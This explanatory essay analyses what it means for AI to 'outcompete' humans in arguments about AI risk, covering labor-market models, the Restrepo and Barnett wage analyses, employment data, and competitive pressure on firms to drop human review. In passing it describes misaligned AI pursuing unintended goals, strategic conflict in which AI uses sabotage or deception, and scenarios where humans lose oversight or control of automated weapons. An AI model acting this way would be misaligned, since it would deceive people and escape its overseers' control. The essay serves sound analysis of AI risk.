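# What it means for AI to outcompete humans in arguments about AI risk

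## The different contests the word "outcompete" can refer to

An argument for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) gives reasons to think that AI could either kill everyone or leave humanity with very little say over its own future. *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a wiki page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, has eleven such arguments, and they describe quite different dangers. In one, a small group uses AI to get a weapon that nobody can defend against. In another, events speed up until people can no longer react in time.

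Many of them, though, depend on AI beating humans at something. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) sets out the clearest example, the "second species" argument, in four steps. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans think and coordinate better. Any new "species" that surpassed humans in those abilities would come to dominate humans in the same way. AI will in effect be such a species. So AI will dominate humans. Writers on AI risk often say that AI "outcompetes" humans in this scenario, but they also use the word for several other events.

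Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do all the work people do, though many authors count only mental work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and notes that a few people think it has already arrived. The difference between these definitions matters for claims about competition, because a system that could do every desk job but couldn't install a boiler would count as AGI under the narrower definition and still leave plumbers in work.

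A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It need not be malicious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, gives a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong aim.

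Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. People might go extinct, or they might live on, even comfortably, without a say in the decisions that matter. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe disempowered humans as unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They call this an existential catastrophe, a term other authors use for extinction. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reported that Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, also spoke out against a "handover" of society to AI in November 2026.

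### One verb, several contests

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses "out-compete" for very different contests within a few pages. A passage on automation reads, "Companies that choose not to adopt AIs would likely be out-competed". In that contest, companies lose to other companies, and people are in charge of both. A little further on, the paper likens AI systems to an invasive species "with the potential to out-compete humans", which would make humanity the loser.

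Kulveit and colleagues use the verb for a contest over things that are in short supply, and warn that people could lose energy, raw materials and land to AI. This differs from competition for jobs because people who have never worked could also lose. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also uses the verb for contests between AI systems alone, in which less altruistic systems crowd out more altruistic ones.

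Hendrycks and colleagues argue openly that one contest feeds another: companies automate to keep up with their rivals, developers copy the AI systems that sell best, and in the end those systems leave humans behind. They may be right, but steps in this argument could fail, and using "outcompete" for each contest makes those steps easy to skip. People do skip them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks public arguments about AI risk into their parts, records one speaker who reasons in three steps: competition and evolution shape artificial minds, future AI outcompetes and displaces biological humans, and then artificial minds dominate and the human era ends. The middle step contains nearly everything a reader would want to know, but it doesn't specify what humans are displaced from.

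### Outperforming is not outcompeting

To outcompete someone is to gain something at their expense by doing better under the rule that decides who gets it. This differs from outperforming them, which only requires scoring higher on a task or test.

AI Impacts uses the pocket calculator as a counterexample to the idea that cognitive superiority brings dominance, since calculators outperform every human at sums but don't dominate anyone. Employers' use of calculators did help end paid work for clerks who did sums all day, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than being dominated.

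A competitor can also win while performing worse. Kulveit and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that AI systems could not always match the best humans at writing stories or making pictures, but people were widely adopting them anyway because they were cheap and could tailor their output to each user. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes performing best, costing least and being ready soonest. Its author briefly searched an AI safety researchers' online forum to see how people there used the word "competitive". They mostly seemed to mean performance, sometimes cost, and sometimes both. A contest can reward any of these or, like a lottery, none of them, so a test score is a poor guide to who will win unless we know what the contest rewards.

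### Five questions to ask

What a claim about outcompeting amounts to depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who are the competitors?
2. What are they competing for?
3. What rule decides the winner?
4. What does the loser lose?
5. Who could change the rule?

Asking who competes, and for what, rules out some bad analogies. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, as Grace and Young observe, and it isn't clear that elephants have dominated beetles. One likely reason is that elephants and beetles mostly want different things.

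How much the loser loses varies widely. A firm that loses a customer can look for another. Grace and Young give the example of relations between countries. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and most colonized countries eventually became independent. Some colonized peoples did not survive, but the record is still evidence against the idea that losing to a stronger party is automatically fatal.

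Whether a loss is permanent depends partly on whether anyone can change the rule that decides the contest. For example, a legislature can require a human signature on court translations. When variants compete by spreading, a legislature can try to control what spreads, but it can't stop a faster-spreading variant from becoming more common.

Five contests turn up again and again in writing about AI risk, and the answers differ for each.

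| Contest | Who competes | For what | What decides the winner | What the loser loses | Who could change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor competition | Human workers and AI systems | Paid work | Buyers of work choose, mostly on quality and price | Income and bargaining power | Buyers; governments, through taxes, licensing and labor law |
| Competition between adopters | Firms or states that use AI to different degrees | Customers and profit; for states, security and influence | Markets reward low costs and good products; between states, economic and military strength counts | Market share or the whole business; for states, security or independence | Governments can bind firms; states have to reach agreements with one another |
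| Natural selection | Variants in a population: versions of AI systems or, in some arguments, AI systems and humans together | A larger share of the future population | The variant that spreads faster becomes more common | Its share, and perhaps in the end its existence | Nobody can change the principle; whoever controls copying can change which variants spread |
| Resource competition | People and AI systems, or the owners of those systems | Land, energy and raw materials | In a market, the highest bidder wins; elsewhere law or force decides | Affordable necessities and, at worst, the means to stay alive | Legislatures and courts, for as long as they can enforce their decisions |
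| Strategic conflict | Humans and misaligned AI systems | Control of weapons, infrastructure and the AI systems themselves | No agreed rule: the side whose plan works despite the other's resistance wins | Control over the future, possibly life | Perhaps nobody once it has begun; beforehand, the people who decide what AI systems can reach |

In strategic conflict, each side plans against the other and may use force, sabotage or deception. The other contests don't require either side to plan against the other. For example, a person can lose a job, or a species can lose its habitat, to a rival that never considered them.

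Competition between adopters has its own row in the table, even though humans run both sides, because the winners may have to hand work and decisions to AI in order to win. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a company without AI to a clothing company with manual looms, which could not keep up with companies that had industrial ones. If they are right, a manager who would like to keep her staff, or keep a person checking the AI system's decisions, has a strong reason not to, because she could lose business to rivals. People would then hand over the work and the decisions even if no AI system wanted either. Workers at the winning company can also lose. When a company automates its call center and takes customers from a rival, its own call-center staff lose their jobs.

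The same goes for states. Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build AGI: a rival could get there first, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. A country could build AGI before its rival, and its citizens could still lose control of their future to that AGI.

### A translator loses her clients

Suppose a freelance translator turns German instruction manuals into English. Her main client, a dishwasher maker, drops her and pays a monthly fee for an AI system to translate its manuals. Within a year her other clients do the same. This scenario is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research finding that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

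She has lost the labor competition outright. She and the AI system competed to translate the manuals, the clients chose the AI system, and she lost her income. The clients could change their minds, or a government could require human translators for safety instructions.

Competition between adopters may well have pushed the dishwasher maker to use AI, if other manufacturers had already cut their costs. The translator wasn't a competitor in that contest, but she would have been if she had run a translation agency that didn't use AI.

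Natural selection may be occurring among the AI systems. If this one sells well, its developer will probably build the next version from it and rival developers will imitate it, so it will spread at the expense of other designs. But none of this has changed how many children the translator has, which is still two.

She is poorer, but she has not been disempowered. She still has her house. The data center that runs the AI system uses electricity, which has perhaps raised her bills slightly, but she can still afford food and shelter. There has been no strategic conflict, because the system had no plan concerning her, and she is as safe as she was. She can still vote for a party that promises to tax AI services or support displaced workers.

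She could lose more later. If she finds no other work, she may have to sell the house. If nearly everybody loses their income, votes may come to count for less, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Each of these is a further claim that needs its own evidence. A bridging premise is an extra claim like these, which takes an argument from winning one contest to winning another.

The AI system did the translating, but the fees go to the company that owns it. The dishwasher maker saved money, and if it faces real competition, some of the saving will reach people who buy dishwashers, possibly including the translator. In money terms, all the winners are human. The AI system comes out ahead only in the sense that matters for natural selection, because more copies of it are running. This is roughly the sense in which Hendrycks can call the automation of someone's job selfish behavior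 even if the AI has no intent. A loss may also have no winner. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that sufficient disruption from AI could cause humans to lose control without any AI system gaining it.

The AI system may also never have been a competitor. Suppose the dishwasher maker had instead hired a second translator, who uses the same system and finishes ten manuals in the time the first needs for one. Most people would say that the first translator lost to the second, who had a better tool, and they wouldn't count the tool as a competitor. Grace and Young give a related objection to arguments from AI superiority: people already own software that far outperforms them at its task, and this does not generally disempower them.

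Hendrycks and colleagues take the other side, at least for future systems. They think AI that could do everything a human worker does should count as an agent rather than merely a tool. These positions are compatible if they concern different systems, and the translator's case suggests how those systems might differ. An AI translation service would compete with her in the full sense if it kept what it won and used it for its own aims. For example, it might spend its fees on more servers, which the dishwasher maker's subscription does not do. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems will effectively own themselves.

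## Competition for paid work

A worker who competes with AI can lose a task, a job, or the ability to earn a living. The translator would have lost only a task if she had kept the dishwasher maker's contract and corrected first drafts written by the AI system. She might even have earned more that way, by getting through more manuals. Instead she lost the job, though people who lose one job often find another. The worst outcome would be that no job open to her paid enough to live on, which economists call a wage below subsistence. This could happen without any unemployment, since everyone who wants a job could have one at ten cents an hour.

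Automation so far has mostly brought the milder losses. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) points out that machines have taken over much human work in the last two centuries, yet average wages rose and mass unemployment never became permanent. So anyone who argues that AI will leave workers destitute has to explain why AI would be different from earlier machines.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

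The usual reply to fears about AI and jobs is that people will always have a comparative advantage at something. A worker has a comparative advantage at a task if they give up less of other output to do it than a rival would. This is easy to confuse with absolute advantage, which means being better at the task than the rival. A worker can be worse than a rival at every task and still have a comparative advantage at one of them.

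Suppose an AI server competes with a person at translating manuals and designing circuit boards.

| | Manuals in a day | or circuit boards in a day | Boards given up per manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI server | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

The server has the absolute advantage in both designing boards and translating manuals. But it gives up one board for each manual it translates, while the person gives up only a fifth of a board, so the person has the comparative advantage in manuals. If the person designs one fewer board and translates 5 more manuals, the server can translate 3 fewer manuals and design 3 more boards. Together they produce 2 more manuals and 2 more boards that day, and there is a gain to share however good the server is.

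The person can keep the comparative advantage in manuals and still earn much less. Suppose the server rents for $2,000 a day, so machine translation costs $20 a manual. No client will pay a person more than that for the same quality, so the person makes at most $100 a day. Then suppose engineers improve the server until it can do 10,000 manuals or 10,000 boards a day, at the same rent. The last column of the table doesn't change, so the person still has the comparative advantage in manuals. But machine translation now costs 20 cents a manual, so the person makes at most $1 a day.

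A dollar now buys five manuals or five boards, as $100 did before. The person is no worse off if the price of everything else people need has fallen just as far, but goes hungry if bread still costs $3 a loaf. The server's rent might also rise, because a server that produces a hundred times as much is worth more to bidders. At a rent of $200,000 a day, the person would make $100 again. Most of the disagreement about AGI and wages is over the price of necessities and the rent for servers.

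Barnett accepts the principle of comparative advantage but says it is compatible with wages "falling to arbitrarily low levels". *Why I’m worried about job loss*, a reply to a more optimistic essay, argues that the principle also doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who gets the gains.

### A model in which compute sets the wage

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages in the long run if AI could do every kind of work. For each kind of work, he writes

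X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of work that gets done, L is the human labor that goes into it, Q is the computing power, or "compute", and α is how much compute it takes to replace one unit of human labor, such as an hour. AGI in this model means that α is finite for every kind of work, including physical work, where computers control machines, and therapy, where α might be enormous. Restrepo also assumes that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

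The plus sign in the formula means that compute can replace people completely, with no step that requires a person.

Restrepo then separates two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, and its price still has a limit. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and, possibly, academic economics as examples.

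In the long run, AI does all of the bottleneck work, perhaps with people working alongside it. Restrepo notes that this seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, which might suggest that people would keep some bottleneck work. He answers that the number of people is limited. If only people did some essential job, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would eventually become worthwhile to use compute for that job too. People may permanently keep some supplementary work because it isn't worth the compute to automate.

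An hour of human work is then worth the compute it saves. The ceiling on the hourly wage is A × CEU, where A is the price of a unit of compute and CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the amount of compute needed to replace an hour of the worker's labor at whichever of their tasks is hardest to replace. If that takes 10 units at $3 each, the ceiling is $30. If it takes 0.1 units, the ceiling is $0.30. Workers earn exactly the ceiling if AI also performs their hardest-to-replace task. They earn less if AI could perform that task but nobody has automated it, because a higher wage would make automating it worthwhile.

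The ceiling stays fixed while compute and the economy keep growing, so labor's share of national income tends to zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. At Restrepo's upper figure of 10^18 flops (arithmetic operations per second) per brain, all the people now alive total about 10^28. He cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54, which would put labor's share below a trillionth of a trillionth. But he puts computers' current peak capacity at 10^21, less than a thousandth of humanity's total even at his lower figure for the brain.

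Wages can be a nearly zero share of total income and still provide a decent living if the total is big enough, and Restrepo argues that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked the way people used to, they would produce 1% of the old output and earn the old wages. In a competitive economy, resources already go where they produce the most, so this move can't raise total output. The movers must therefore have been producing, and earning, at least as much outside the zone.

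That is consistent with a ceiling of 30 cents because A changes too. If AI becomes a hundred times more efficient at every kind of work, α falls to a hundredth everywhere, but each unit of compute produces a hundred times as much. A therefore rises a hundredfold in real terms, and the ceiling on wages stays the same. A worker's ceiling drops from $30 to 30 cents when their own skill becomes cheap to replace and most other skills don't. The result about wages concerns only the total, so in the model some people can be ruined while the average rises.

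How workers fare during the transition depends on whether compute or know-how is the limit. If compute is the limit, AI takes over tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If know-how is the limit and there is compute to spare, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and workers can lose a large part of their income at once. In the meantime, workers with skills that AI can't yet copy earn a premium. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, sees this already happening in the building trades, where workers on data center projects earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32% more than those on other projects. The difference might be such a premium, but a rush to build anything would raise builders' pay.

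### Objections to the model

Restrepo presented the paper at a conference with three discussants. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) like the general approach but consider the benefit to workers "much less assured".

One of the discussants' reasons is that Restrepo compares a world with no automation to a world with full automation. People today live with partial automation, and moving to full automation might leave them worse off even if it would be better for them than having none. Wages for a job have tended to fall when machines have taken over its most expert part. The discussants also doubt that workers would keep receiving the full value of what they produce if the shareholders of AGI firms had overwhelming political power.

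The discussants also raise a problem about demand. They argue that no amount of compute could replace an athlete, because people watch sports partly to see humans struggle. This preference helps athletes more than it helps anyone else. The discussants themselves show that the economy can grow without limit even if AI never does every job, provided it does enough of them.

The discussants also object about timing. The annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and although the chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, they are subject to the same physical limits. The discussants also cite a study of computer vision, which estimated that for many tasks AI could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Slower growth in compute would postpone Restrepo's long run,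 but only an end to that growth would prevent it. The discussants think such an end is possible.

The most damaging objection is that Restrepo's model economy uses only labor and compute, and doubling both doubles output. A real economy also needs inputs that more labor or compute can't produce. The discussants give the example of rare earth minerals, and say that AI would have to substitute for materials, space and energy as well as workers to get Restrepo's results. Barnett had based an argument on this point nine months earlier.

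### Barnett's model, with land in it

Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, starts from a standard formula for the output of an economy:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c, where a + b + c = 1

L is labor, K is capital such as factories and railways, and W is land, or any other essential input that nobody can make more of. A is the level of technology (Restrepo used the same letter for the price of compute). In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is

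wage = a A L^(a−1) K^b W^c

Since a is less than 1, adding labor pushes the wage down, and adding capital or improving technology pushes it up. Barnett then counts AGI as labor. If AI can do any job a person can, running a billion copies of it has the same effect on wages as adding a billion workers.

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. If AGI multiplies the labor supply by 1,000 and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 6% of its original level. If capital also grows by a factor of 1,000, the wage falls only to 50%, and a doubling of technology would offset that fall. Even if both grow a millionfold, the wage falls only to 25%.

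In this model, wages could crash if AI workers multiply faster than the factories and railways they work with. Barnett thinks that is possible, since the world's supply of compute doubles every few years and nobody could double the American railroad network in that time. But he also thinks technological progress could more than offset the downward pressure on wages for many years, as it did after the Industrial Revolution. With these numbers, the fixed supply of land lowers wages much less, though the effect would be larger if land were harder to replace than the formula assumes.

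The limit on land is permanent, but Barnett argues that technological progress must eventually end. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At some point progress will slow, while the number of AI workers keeps growing and the amount of land stays fixed.

Without AGI, hunger would limit how far wages could fall. When wages are too low to live on, people die or have fewer children, so the supply of labor shrinks and wages recover. Most people lived roughly this way before the Industrial Revolution. AI workers need energy rather than food, so the lower limit on wages becomes the cost of that energy. If this is less than the cost of feeding a person who produces the same output, wages can settle below what keeps a person alive.

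Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years of his writing, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These odds are his own judgment, not an output of the model, and also take into account laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to deal with a person, and a reluctance to trust AI with management.

In both models, AI can do every job, but Barnett's model includes an essential input in fixed supply and Restrepo's does not. If c is zero in Barnett's formula, multiplying labor and capital by the same factor leaves wages unchanged. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about the zone without AI fails if land is added to his model, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for the zone's land.

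He replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This second reply is correct about humanity as a whole, as long as humans own those factors. But Barnett's result is the relevant one for a tenant with no savings, who owns no land. Barnett's assumption is also more realistic, since real economies clearly use land and minerals. How soon it starts to matter is much less clear, and can't be worked out from his formula.

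### The case for well-paid humans

The economics blogger Noah Smith is probably the best-known optimist. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he argues that people could have plentiful, well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, provided that something limits the amount of AI without limiting humans. The essay is often read as claiming that comparative advantage will save everyone's job, a reading Smith complains about in his 2026 repost.

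In Smith's example, a gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in an hour-long appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same hour. The AI produces five times as much as the human in the appointment, but using it there means giving up $2,000 of engineering. So it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and have the human see the patient.

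This works as long as compute stays expensive. Suppose instead that a clinic could rent another gigaflop for $900. The clinic would make $100 after paying for the AI doctor's compute, so the human doctor would have to work for $100 or less to compete. If the gigaflop cost $700, the clinic would make $300 with the AI, and the human couldn't match that even by working for free.

Smith answers this objection by arguing that as AI becomes more abundant, society gets richer and people bid more for AI's most valuable uses, so the cost of using AI for anything else rises "without limit". Restrepo's model contradicts this. In the model, the total value of compute does grow without limit, but the price of one more unit, which wages depend on, settles at a constant because each addition to the stock makes the next unit slightly less valuable.

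Smith's other answer is that chips are hard to make. The cost of a chip factory doubles every four years or so, and taking energy away from households doesn't get around that. The blogger Steve Newman pressed him on this by email, asking in *Conversation with Noah Smith* why someone who cared only about material wealth would feed and house inefficient human workers when the same resources could go into more chip factories. Smith replied that whether the resources could be redirected this way depends on the technology, and that governments could prevent it by limiting the energy that goes to data centers.

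By the end of the exchange, Smith and Newman agreed on nearly everything. If nature or the law limits how much AI there can be, people should have plenty of work. If there is no such limit, governments could redistribute the wealth. If they don't, and AI replaces all human skills, a potentially large part of the population becomes destitute. But Newman doesn't expect a natural limit. Smith, the optimist, has conceded most of Barnett's point. He now says openly that the economic danger is AI using up the land and energy that people need, and he grants that horses had a comparative advantage too.

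Maxwell Tabarrok, another optimist, relies more on history. Workers have received 50 to 60% of output for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost everything that people did for a living in 1800. When machines made food and cloth cheap, people spent the savings on other things, which gave other people work. Tabarrok also points out that the average worker got richer even though population growth, cities and global trade have already exposed them to huge numbers of smarter rivals.

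These are good reasons not to panic about the automation of any particular job, but they are weaker evidence about AGI. Until now, machines have always required people for some tasks, which kept wages up as machines improved. In Smith's own summary of a model by the economists Korinek and Suh, human labor gains from machines until they take over the last task, when wages drop abruptly, though not to zero. We can't infer much about what happens after that point from two centuries of data from before it. The clever rivals also each took about twenty years to raise and had to be fed, while a company that owns an AI worker can copy it in minutes.

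Tabarrok accepts that comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee anyone enough to eat. He expects people to remain imperfect substitutes for AI, and to spend what they earn from owning AI on things that other people make. He may be right. The top chess players still make a living from chess, years after engines became better than every human, but few people do.

### The evidence so far

None of the evidence yet concerns wages below subsistence. It bears on whether people are losing tasks and jobs.

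In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the report compares American white-collar employment with its growth trend from 2005 to 2019. There are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall mostly to employers hiring fewer people rather than firing them.

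There are signs that AI is part of this. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. But the researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring binge as possible causes. These better fit the start of the shortfall in April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old. The 1.5 million figure also depends on a trend line that assumes white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace.

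Newer figures suggest the opposite. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that American employers had 214,000 more openings in October than in September. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the fields that look most exposed to AI. Layoffs stayed near historic lows, at 1%, and analysts expected unemployment to hold at 4.1%. One month of openings is weak evidence, especially since the hiring rate didn't change. But employers would be unlikely to advertise for more white-collar workers if AI were already outcompeting them in most fields.

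Researchers can observe programmers' output better than that of any other workers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with records of their AI use, to compare developers who took up AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

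Coding output grew much more than the amount of software that reached users. IT Brew, a trade publication, reports that interactive agents raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests (proposals to add code to a project) by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. The researchers also found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. The elasticity measures how readily firms swap one for the other. At 0.25, if AI effort becomes half as expensive relative to human effort, firms use only about 19% more of it for each unit of human effort. In Restrepo's formula the elasticity is infinite, so firms use only whichever is cheaper. Software production in these data was far from what his model describes, because the developers had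 lost some tasks but the tasks they still had were delaying the rest of the work.

A study inside one firm found that more of the gain carried through to output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers whose company had told them to double their output with AI. They doubled their pull requests after each had used the tool for about nine months. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests they weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to hit the target. They worked a little more, with active days rising from 14.1 to 15.2 a month and activity outside office hours from 7% to 11%, but this change is too small to explain the doubling. The study can't show whether a firm whose programmers produce twice as much would need half as many of them or want twice as much software.

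The benchmark closest to actual competition for paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which is built from real freelance jobs (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human professionals spent over 6,000 hours on the projects, which were worth more than $140,000 in total, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each. An AI agent attempts the whole project and succeeds if its result is as good as a client would expect from a professional.

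When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the success rate had reached 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The top rate had risen sixfold in about nine months, but the best of these agents still failed on about five projects out of six. Newer models would probably do better.

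Even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas in most jobs somebody has to work out what the client wants and what to do when that changes. But the score may understate the competition because it ignores price. A client who can get slightly worse work for $5 may not want to spend $600.

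### Low wages and poor lives

Even if the pessimists are right and within a few decades no human can earn a living by working, people wouldn't necessarily be poor. Many retired people live well now without earning wages.

Barnett's forecast is about wages, and he says he isn't arguing that people will starve after AGI. They could live on dividends, government payments or charity, and his overall guess about the future is "broadly optimistic". Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. Smith has suggested nationalizing natural resources and paying the proceeds to everyone, much as Alaska does with its oil money. If output is as high as these models allow, even a small share of it would provide substantial income.

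People living on dividends or benefits would still need someone to keep paying them. Unlike workers, they can't threaten to stop working, which is part of why Kulveit and colleagues worry about politics after mass automation. Barnett doesn't rule out that people could eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Low wages would then matter a great deal, because people would have nothing else to live on.

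## Competition between the firms and states that use AI

In Restrepo's model, firms automate a task whenever AI can do it more cheaply. Real managers can refuse, but a common argument is that refusing won't help for long, because rivals that automate will take their business.

In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks illustrates this with a story about a CEO who has an AI assistant. At first the assistant drafts emails and suggests purchases. It does well, so the CEO gives it the whole inbox and then access to bank accounts, and checks its work less as months pass without a mistake. The CEO sees companies with tighter limits on AI falling behind, and hands over more. Companies that resist "don't stand a chance", and eventually the CEO is in charge mostly in name. Hendrycks expects the same to happen with countries.

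The argument needs four premises:

1. An organization gains an advantage by letting AI make decisions without human approval.
2. The advantage is large.
3. Rivals can't agree to do without it.
4. Organizations that do without it shrink or disappear.

The losers in this contest are firms and states. The winners may be firms and states too, with people still collecting the profits.

### What a firm gains by dropping human review

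Using AI is different from handing decisions to it. A dishwasher maker can have an AI system plan its purchasing and still have an employee approve every order. Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison with manual looms is a reason for the firm to use the AI system, but not a reason to keep or remove the employee.

Suppose human approval costs $2 an order and catches every mistake, and a mistake costs $5,000 on average. If the AI system gets one order in 1,000 wrong, approval prevents an average of $5 in losses per order, so it is worth the $2. If a better system gets one in 10,000 wrong, approval prevents only 50 cents in losses per order, and the firm gains $1.50 an order by dropping it. So handing over control can become profitable when a firm switches to a better AI system.

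The firm doesn't know how often its system makes mistakes. A system that gets one order in 1,000 wrong still has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 orders without a mistake. A firm that stops requiring approval after a year without mistakes may be taking a bad risk, but it will have lower costs than its rivals until the system makes a costly mistake. Competition can therefore reward firms for handing over control before anyone knows whether they should.

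The firm also counts only the mistakes it pays for. If a bad order leads to a faulty heating element that burns down somebody's kitchen, the cost to the firm depends on liability law.

In some businesses, the delay matters more than the $2. If AI takes an hour to prepare a decision and a person takes an hour to approve it, dropping approval doubles the speed. If a better AI system takes one minute, dropping approval makes the process 61 times faster. This is probably the best reason to think the advantage will grow as AI improves, at least where saving an hour wins customers, which it seldom does in selling dishwashers.

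### How quickly the slower firm shrinks

Suppose two firms each have half of a market, and one of them drops human review and grows 5% a year faster than the other. After 20 years, the faster firm is 1.05^20, or about 2.65, times as big as the slower one. The slower firm still has 1/(1 + 2.65), or about 27%, of the market.

| Growth advantage per year | Slower firm's share after 5 years | After 20 years | Years until its share falls to 1% |
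|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 27% | 94 |
| 20% | 29% | 2.5% | 25 |
| 50% | 12% | 0.03% | 11 |

A slower firm has no chance of surviving with a 50% disadvantage, but with a 5% disadvantage it could outlast the careers of everyone who works there. It might not even shrink. If the whole market grows by 4% a year, the firm sells about 20% more after 20 years than it did at the start.

Dropping human review is also unlikely to give a firm a lasting 5% advantage in growth, because it cuts costs only once. A firm that saves 10% this year will still be saving 10% next year, not 20%. To keep growing faster than its rival for 20 years, it has to invest the savings well or get more out of each improvement in AI than the rival does.

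A firm can go bankrupt long before its market share gets near zero. If both firms make a profit of 3% on sales, and the faster one uses its savings to cut prices by 5%, the slower one loses money on every sale once it matches the cut. How quickly the slower firm goes bankrupt depends on how readily customers switch and how long its owners or lenders will tolerate losses.

In practice, inefficient firms often survive. *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson, 2012) finds that within narrow American manufacturing industries, such as saw blades, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically gets almost twice as much output from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, puts the ratio at 3 to 1 in China and 5 to 1 in India, and describes the gaps as persistent.

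If a saw blade plant can stay open while a rival gets twice as much from the same steel and labor, a firm can probably afford to pay somebody to approve orders. More productive plants do tend to grow and less productive ones to close, but this happens slowly. It could happen much faster with AI if automated firms were 20 times as productive as others.

These figures also have a less comforting interpretation. Productivity gaps last partly because good management is hard to copy, but an AI system is easy to copy, or at least to buy. A firm that has fallen behind can subscribe to the same system as its rival and get rid of its human reviewers too. The prediction that firms which refuse will disappear would then be wrong, because the firm would survive, but people who want humans to keep making the decisions would still have lost.

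### Where the pressure is stronger

Some markets have room for only one or two winners. People join a social network because other people are on it, so a small lead can turn into a large one. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that platforms which refused to use addictive recommendation algorithms lost influence to platforms that used them. In financial trading, a program that waits for a person may miss the trade. They also describe the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes, though the market quickly recovered.

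War is even harsher than competition between firms, because a country can't settle for a partial victory the way a firm can live on 27% of a market. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI will speed up combat until people can't follow it, and that armed forces will then have to let AI decide. They imagine leaders who think that automating weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Many leaders would take the 10% chance, even if losing control could mean human extinction. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

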